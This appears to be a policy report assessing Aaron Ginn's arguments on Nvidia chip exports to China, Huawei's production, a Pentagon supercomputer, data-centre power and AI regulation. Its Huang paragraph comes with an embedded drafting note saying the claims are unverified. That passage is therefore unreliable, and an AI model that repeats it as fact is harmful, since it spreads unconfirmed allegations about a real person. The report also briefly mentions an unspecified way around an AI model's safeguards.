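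McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, made a median and a high estimate for 2026. The median estimate starts from the high end of public projections for 2025 and assumes further growth, and the high one doubles that.

| Estimate for 2026 | Ascend chips | H100 equivalents at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ginn | 5 million | 3 million |
| McGuire, high | 2 million | 1.2 million |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | 600,000 |

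The conversion overstates McGuire's two totals, because half of his chips are the newer Ascend 950, which has less raw processing power than the 910C. Even by his high estimate, Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. On the same basis, Ginn's 5 million chips would come to roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output.

Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) give Ginn some support in *The Lithography Loophole*, which judged that China's several hundred older lithography machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Each 910C needs two dies and high-bandwidth memory, which has been scarce in China. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, for lack of memory. China could therefore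 print millions of dies and still produce far fewer than 5 million chips. Ginn expected Huawei's memory partner, CXMT, to solve the memory shortage with stockpiled Japanese tools.

Ginn also expected in May 2025 that Huawei would offer something comparable to an H100 within about twelve months. That looks wrong for a single chip, since Huawei's published plans don't include one that beats the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory) until the end of 2027. Huawei can get closer by linking hundreds of weaker chips into one system, but that uses up more of its limited supply.

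### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, as Becher recounts in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. In August it agreed to license the exports in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Ginn reportedly saw the payment, which had to be voluntary, as a legal workaround.

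On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Ginn supported this on TBPN the next day, according to TBPN Digest. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply in any year before 2028 or 2029. But the Institute for Progress (2026) estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* that the new rule could permit up to one million.

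The government now takes its share through a tariff. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) says that on 13 January the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing the sales, and that Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on the chips the next day. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips bound for China pass through the United States first, so the import tariff works as an export fee. Wang and Delach write in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the rule also requires an outside laboratory to test the chips and caps sales to China at half of sales to American customers.

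Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing cleared 400,000 chips for those three early in the year but later restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, even though Chinese companies faced growing demand for computing power. Those H200s have about as much raw processing power as all the chips Huawei would make in 2026, on McGuire's median estimate. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

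Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That would be at most 96,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price Burga's figures imply for an H100. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, gave no reason.

Kress was running the company at the time. Huang had resigned on 12 November amid allegations of an affair with a Chinese spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, saying it had heard from senior US officials and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. Independent directors are still investigating.

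Note: I can't verify the resignation, the allegations, the reinstatement or the investigation. This paragraph shouldn't go in the report unless reliable sources confirm them.

Meanwhile, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad, according to the Center for a New American Security. Around the same time, it began to require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Renting chips had let Chinese developers keep using CUDA whatever Beijing decided about imports, so by Ginn's logic closing off that access should help Huawei too.

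### Did the sales make China dependent?

Ginn was right that Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 he reportedly described a split between firms such as Alibaba, which wanted to buy, and the government, which was pressing them to justify their orders. He thought American sales could widen this split. The split was real, but the government has mostly prevailed. Few H200s have reached China, mainly for the reason Pottinger and Tobin gave, so it is unclear whether companies that bought them in bulk would have found it hard to switch away from Nvidia.

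Beijing's caution rests partly on the same reasoning as Ginn's. Wang and Delach surveyed Chinese commentary on the H200 and found a July 2025 warning in the *People's Daily* that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock in customers. Ginn's first op-ed on the subject appeared the same month. Chinese writers also pointed out that companies had built systems around the H20 before Washington cut off supplies without notice. Dependence gives Washington leverage only if it can threaten to stop sales, but each threat gives Chinese buyers another reason to look for other suppliers.

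Ginn can fairly say that American policy made this worse. CSIS's *Export Controls* also concludes that the controls led China to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. In December 2025 he argued, according to TBPN Digest's summary, that China would build up its chip industry regardless, but that free access to Nvidia chips would leave Beijing with less political cover for forcing companies to use Huawei's inferior ones. The events of 2026 are a poor test of free access, since the H200 came with a 25 per cent fee, a cap and slow licensing. Still, Beijing held back imports when a much better chip was on offer. Ginn's strategy needs Beijing to let companies buy Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with his own statement in autumn 2025 that Beijing "bans Nvidia anyway".

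McGuire also misjudged Beijing. He thought it was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a bargaining tactic to get stronger chips, but Beijing restricted those too once they were available.

The December 2025 interview is Ginn's latest known statement on the question, so it isn't clear what he thinks of the chips in Hong Kong. Huang was still arguing in early December 2026 that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*.

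Chinese companies have been developing alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Ginn noted in *The Compute Cold War* that DeepSeek's R1 model could already run on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025. According to Wang and Delach, Alibaba, one of the approved H200 buyers, went ahead with its own high-end chip for training and inference, the Zhenwu810E, in early 2026.

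## A military supercomputer, data centres and AI regulation

Ginn also wants the American government to buy GPUs itself. In a Fox News op-ed, he proposed that the Pentagon build a "strategic supercomputer" powerful enough to deter wars. The op-ed links to a headline with Trump as president-elect, so it probably came out within a few weeks of his inauguration in January 2025.

### The supercomputer as a deterrent

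A country deters an attack by convincing the enemy that it would lose more than it gained. Ginn's supercomputer would increase an attacker's losses by running cyberweapons that break codes, paralyse economies and disable weapons from the inside. It would also reduce what China could gain by invading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, because the United States would already have a large stock of GPUs installed if an invasion cut off the supply. In peacetime the armed forces would use the machine to simulate battles and sift data from satellites and drones, and scientists and civilian agencies could share it.

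Ginn's plan had become more military by April 2025. In an interview that month, according to TBPN Digest, he wanted the government to own the world's largest GPU cluster, keep its location secret and use it mainly for military training. That would make the cluster harder to share with scientists, and sharing it was part of the argument that it would be good value. He also reportedly ruled out borrowing capacity from Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an op-ed on chips for classified systems, agrees that an army may need thousands of chips to retrain its AI models quickly during a war, but proposes commercial backup as the solution.

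The comparison with nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the proposal. In a Stanford thesis on cyberweapons, Cirenza (2015) grants that they resemble nuclear weapons in range and speed, but argues that nuclear weapons became a deterrent because of unique features, including their sheer destructiveness. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without using up the arsenal, but a cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw the target doesn't know about, and demonstrating it helps the target fix the flaw. Washington could therefore show Beijing the supercomputer but not what it could break. Nuclear powers also keep missiles on submarines so that a surprise attack can't destroy them all, whereas a single site drawing hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide and easy to bomb.

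Ginn writes that a country can outbuild and outthink its opponents in proportion to its computing power. Nuclear deterrence doesn't work like that, because a country with a few dozen warheads can deter one with thousands. If he is right about proportion, the side with the smaller computer deters very little, and both sides have to keep buying more computing power. He accepts part of this, writing in the op-ed that a supercomputer would not provide nuclear-level deterrence without the right software, models, doctrine and diplomacy, and that strategists would have to manage the resulting arms race. In April he reportedly compared the project to Los Alamos, where, as he saw it, the aim was to be first rather than to keep a secret. The United States did build the bomb first, but the Soviet Union tested its own four years later with the help of spies at Los Alamos.

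The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his views on China. If military strength grows with computing power, selling GPUs to China makes China stronger. Yet TBPN Digest's *Aaron Ginn on why America must become an AI exporter like Boeing* (2025) reports that by June 2025 he was arguing that nobody had described a credible way for GPUs to give China a military capability it lacked. In December he reportedly said it was wrong to think of GPUs like an F-35. He answers that China's army could use Huawei's chips instead, but that again depends on Huawei's output.

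### What the supercomputer would cost

Ginn put the cost at less than 5 per cent of the military aid given to Ukraine, or roughly the price of 80 F-35 fighters. The Pentagon was paying about $82.5 million on average for each Air Force F-35, engine included, so 80 would cost about $6.6 billion. Whether that matches the Ukraine figure depends on whose aid he meant.

| Total | Amount | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
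| US military aid since February 2022, State Department, January 2025 | about $66 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Military aid from all donors to the end of 2024, Kiel Institute | about €130 billion (roughly $135 billion) | $6.8 billion |
| All US funding approved by Congress in response to the war, civilian and military | about $175 billion | $8.8 billion |

Ginn's two comparisons differ by a factor of two if he meant only American military aid, which is the natural reading in an article for American taxpayers, but they agree almost exactly if he counted military aid from every donor.

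Even $6.6 billion may be too little for the supercomputer Ginn wants. At $25,000 for each H100, it would buy 264,000 chips, with nothing left for servers, networking, buildings or power. Those chips would need around 370 megawatts, allowing 1.4 kilowatts each for the chip, its share of the server and cooling. Ginn wrote in July 2025 that the largest planned data centres already needed more than a gigawatt. In April he had reportedly made a much larger comparison, with the whole F-35 programme, which he said had cost about $1 trillion in research and development, though most of the programme's lifetime cost is for flying and maintaining the jets. A supercomputer would also have running costs, and it would need new chips every few years to remain the largest in the world.

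Ginn wants the same spending to help pay for American chip factories, through advance market commitments. In these, a buyer promises to purchase a set amount of a product at an agreed price once somebody has developed it. Governments and charities have used the method for vaccines. The manufacturer can show the promise to its lenders, and the buyer pays nothing if the product never arrives. Ginn wants the Pentagon to make this promise for American-made chips that meet military needs.

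The method suits chip factories, which take years to build and are ruinous if orders don't come. But TSMC has announced investments of $165 billion in Arizona, so a single order of $6.6 billion would cover little of the cost of an industry. Ginn wants to buy before a war in the Pacific breaks the supply chain, but chips from factories that don't yet exist might come too late, so the first machine would probably have to use Taiwanese ones. By August 2025, according to TBPN Digest, he thought that making the most advanced chips in the United States was not economically viable and preferred to put such factories in allied countries, perhaps Brazil or Argentina, which would undercut the industrial half of his proposal.

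### Electricity, gas and opposition to data centres

In his July 2025 RealClearWire essay *The Compute Cold War*, Ginn argued that electricity could decide the contest with China. He wrote that American data centres would need another 18 gigawatts by 2030, about three times New York City's current demand, and that China could generate 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States. He gave no source for either figure.

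Both claims are reasonable. China had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, roughly 2.6 times the United States' 1,300. The 18 gigawatts may be too low. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected American data centres' annual electricity use to rise from 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 to between 325 and 580 in 2028. That is an extra 17 to 46 gigawatts of average demand, two years before Ginn's date. But he was wrong that China generates less electricity per person than the rest of the G20, since it generates more per person than Britain, Germany or India.

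China's total is a poor guide to how fast an American developer can get power, because a data centre needs a connection at a particular site, and the wait can be long even where the region has enough power stations. Ginn's reported solution is to burn natural gas in turbines beside the data centre, in states where generators compete to sell electricity. Many developers have done something similar. S&P Global's *Necessity breeds invention* (2026) found that delays in connecting to the grid were pushing them to build gas plants "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the connection. These plants still need turbines and pipelines. In Energy Central's *We have a gas-infrastructure constraint problem*, Andrew Gilbert of the investment firm Energy Capital Partners blamed the constraint on slow delivery of both, along with labour costs and permits, but still expected gas to be the biggest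 source of power for data centres over the next few years.

Ginn was more doubtful about new nuclear plants. He reportedly thought state approvals would delay them and that technology companies had announced some of them partly to press regulators to move faster. States influence where plants go and what utilities can charge, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the reactors. He found Meta's 20-year deal with the Clinton plant in Illinois more credible, since the reactor already exists. The plant was already running, although the summary describes the deal as a restart.

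In December 2025, according to TBPN Digest, Ginn said that, as a rule of thumb, about half of announced data-centre capacity will get built. He blamed power approvals, permits and the difficulty of borrowing without one of the biggest cloud companies as a customer. The rule is plausible, since developers often apply for power in several places for one project. It is hard to test, because many projects announced in 2025 are not due to be finished yet.

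He could have added local opposition, which has become a serious obstacle. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that this opposition has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars. Seven in ten Americans oppose new data centres near their homes, according to a Gallup poll cited in the Washington Examiner's *The data center doomers must be defeated* (2026), an op-ed in favour of building them. Even in Texas, which has the kind of competitive electricity market Ginn prefers, Republican governor Greg Abbott called in July 2026 for a ban on AI data centres in rural neighbourhoods, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI data center backlash is aimed at the wrong target* (2026). Heatmap, an energy news site, found that smaller states such as Maine were considering outright moratoria, but thought a blanket restriction much less likely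 in Virginia, which attracts the most new data centres and has the most conflicts over them.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, say that worries about land, housing and energy prices are legitimate and cross party lines. This is a problem for Ginn's view that the delays reflect a lack of urgency among officials, because some of those officials are doing what their voters want.

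The federal government has tried to speed up data centre development. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told the six regional grid operators it oversees to consider changing their rules for connecting very large customers. The law firm McGuireWoods called this a big step with much more still to come. The government has also opened energy sites and military bases to developers. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, point out that a developer with federal land still needs a lease, an environmental review, power, a grid connection and finance. A permitting bill that would make it easier to build transmission lines and pipelines has reached the House of Representatives. Heatmap reports that its opponents there have concentrated on data centres.

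A shortage of chips may now be delaying data centres as much as a shortage of power. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* concluded in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding constraint on new computing power, because new factories take years to build. Ginn had expected plenty of supply. In *The Compute Cold War* he cited a forecast that TSMC's capacity would double almost every year, and calculated that the deals then under discussion with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates would take only 3.4 per cent of its 2027 output. Even that small share matters more when American companies can't buy all the chips they want.

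### Do GPUs keep their value?

Hydra Host wants investors to think of GPUs as they think of property. In its June 2026 funding post, it claims that GPUs trade above their book value in years three to five. This can be true even of a GPU that has lost most of its value, because book value is what the owner paid minus the depreciation recorded so far. Suppose a company buys a GPU for $25,000 and writes it off in equal steps over five years. After three years its book value is $10,000, so a sale at $11,000 is above book value even though the chip has lost 56 per cent of its price. After five years its book value is zero, so any sale is above it. The post doesn't give the prices or depreciation schedule behind the claim.

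Measuring during the shortage also makes old GPUs look more valuable. They sell well when buyers can't get new ones, and their prices could fall once factories catch up with demand.

The company also says that every dollar spent on equipment through its platform brings in three dollars within three years. To do that, a $25,000 GPU would have to rent for $2.85 an hour, around the clock for three years, even if the server and the building cost nothing.

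Hydra also argues in its post that cheaper AI raises total spending on it. AI companies usually charge by the token. Hydra says the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, and that spending on language models has roughly doubled since late 2025. It calls this Jevons's paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

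The two figures cover different periods, so they can't establish the paradox. If the price had fallen by 90 per cent while spending doubled over the same period, customers would have been buying 20 times as many tokens. But spending doubled in little more than half a year, and the post doesn't include the change in price over those months. Customers may also have spent more because the models got better. The paradox may well hold for AI, as Ginn reportedly predicted in August 2025, but cheaper tokens can also hurt GPU owners, because an old GPU has to produce many more tokens to bring in the same money.

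Ginn's reported views on the risk of a bubble changed within four months. In August 2025 he warned that developers were more likely to build too many data centres than to buy too many GPUs. He said lenders assumed that a building would be useful for 15 to 20 years, when it might have the wrong power layout for later chips or fail to get chips at all, leaving its owner with debts and no tenants. In December he saw no financing bubble, because lenders had been conservative and insisted on firm contracts with creditworthy customers. The summaries may have left out some qualifications, but as reported, his two descriptions of lenders' behaviour are inconsistent. The chip shortage of 2026 fits part of his August warning, since a data centre without chips earns nothing however strong the demand. Hydra arranges loans for data centres, so it benefits when lenders are confident.

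### Permits, safety rules and superhuman AI

Most of Ginn's complaints about regulation concern delay. He contrasts China's "whatever it takes" approach to power with Western attention to environmental compliance, and wrote in his May 2025 *Wall Street Journal* op-ed that "bureaucracy can't outrun the future". He also reportedly thinks regulation discourages American companies from releasing open-weight models and so helps Chinese ones spread.

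People can want faster construction and still support safety rules. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, publicly supported California's SB 53. It has also asked the government to speed up environmental reviews and to lease federal land to data centres so that they can avoid state and local zoning. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* proposes that the government help companies build clusters of at least five gigawatts quickly and, in return, require the companies to protect them against foreign spies.

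Ginn has been less consistent about superhuman AI. In April 2025 he reportedly declined to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Two months later, he warned in his Monroe Doctrine essay that the United States could lose the basis of its power if China "achieves independent AGI" and exports its standards. In *The Compute Cold War* he rejected the idea that one model, like "the bomb", would end the contest.

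In August 2025 Ginn reportedly dismissed many supporters of chip controls as people with an almost religious belief that AI will become godlike and that America must build it first. He is partly right about their reasoning. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also traces the 2023 chip controls and the diffusion rule to the hope that American firms would reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage. It favours looser controls because AI progress seemed to have hit a wall, but later progress has undercut that premise. Some of the people building superhuman AI also fear it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport describes Anthropic employees warning that such systems could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport doesn't believe that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence.

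The case for safety rules doesn't depend on who is right about that. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals and hostile governments, and outsiders can't easily check how well its developer has tested it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their cybersecurity safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. Lawfare reports that Anthropic couldn't identify users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. ChinaTalk described the order as an overnight switch to mandatory regulation by an administration that had favoured leaving the industry alone.

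That supports setting rules in advance. With agreed tests and a procedure for reporting problems, the government might have had an option between doing nothing and taking the models away from every customer. But the episode also supports Ginn's argument. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) sees a conflict between the order and the administration's plan to export American AI, at a time when other countries already want to depend less on the United States. Ginn's known statements all predate the order.

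Ginn's known op-eds and interviews also don't mention the main American bills on AI safety. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to write safety plans before training, include a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) records that the successor bill, SB 53, passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In Congress, supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to add it to a budget bill, but the Senate removed it before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *California's New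 AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Ginn's general dislike of regulation suggests that he would oppose the California bills and perhaps support a moratorium, but that is a guess.

Dean Ball joined the Foundation after helping to write President Trump's AI Action Plan. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI could help people make biological weapons. But he is sceptical of most AI regulation, so a person can take superhuman AI seriously without wanting the controls Ginn attributes to that belief.

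Ginn opposes limits on chip sales and slow approval of power and construction, but he wants the government to own a supercomputer, promise to buy American chips and give tax breaks to companies that use Intel's or TSMC's factories. He has called for a "Marshall Plan for computing", a reference to the American aid programme that helped rebuild Europe after 1945. He would also use tariffs and a registry against Huawei. In October 2025 he went further, proposing in RealClearMarkets that Washington tie foreign aid, trade deals and defence partnerships to the use of American AI. Under that policy, a country that relied on American military support could lose it by choosing another country's chips for a data centre.
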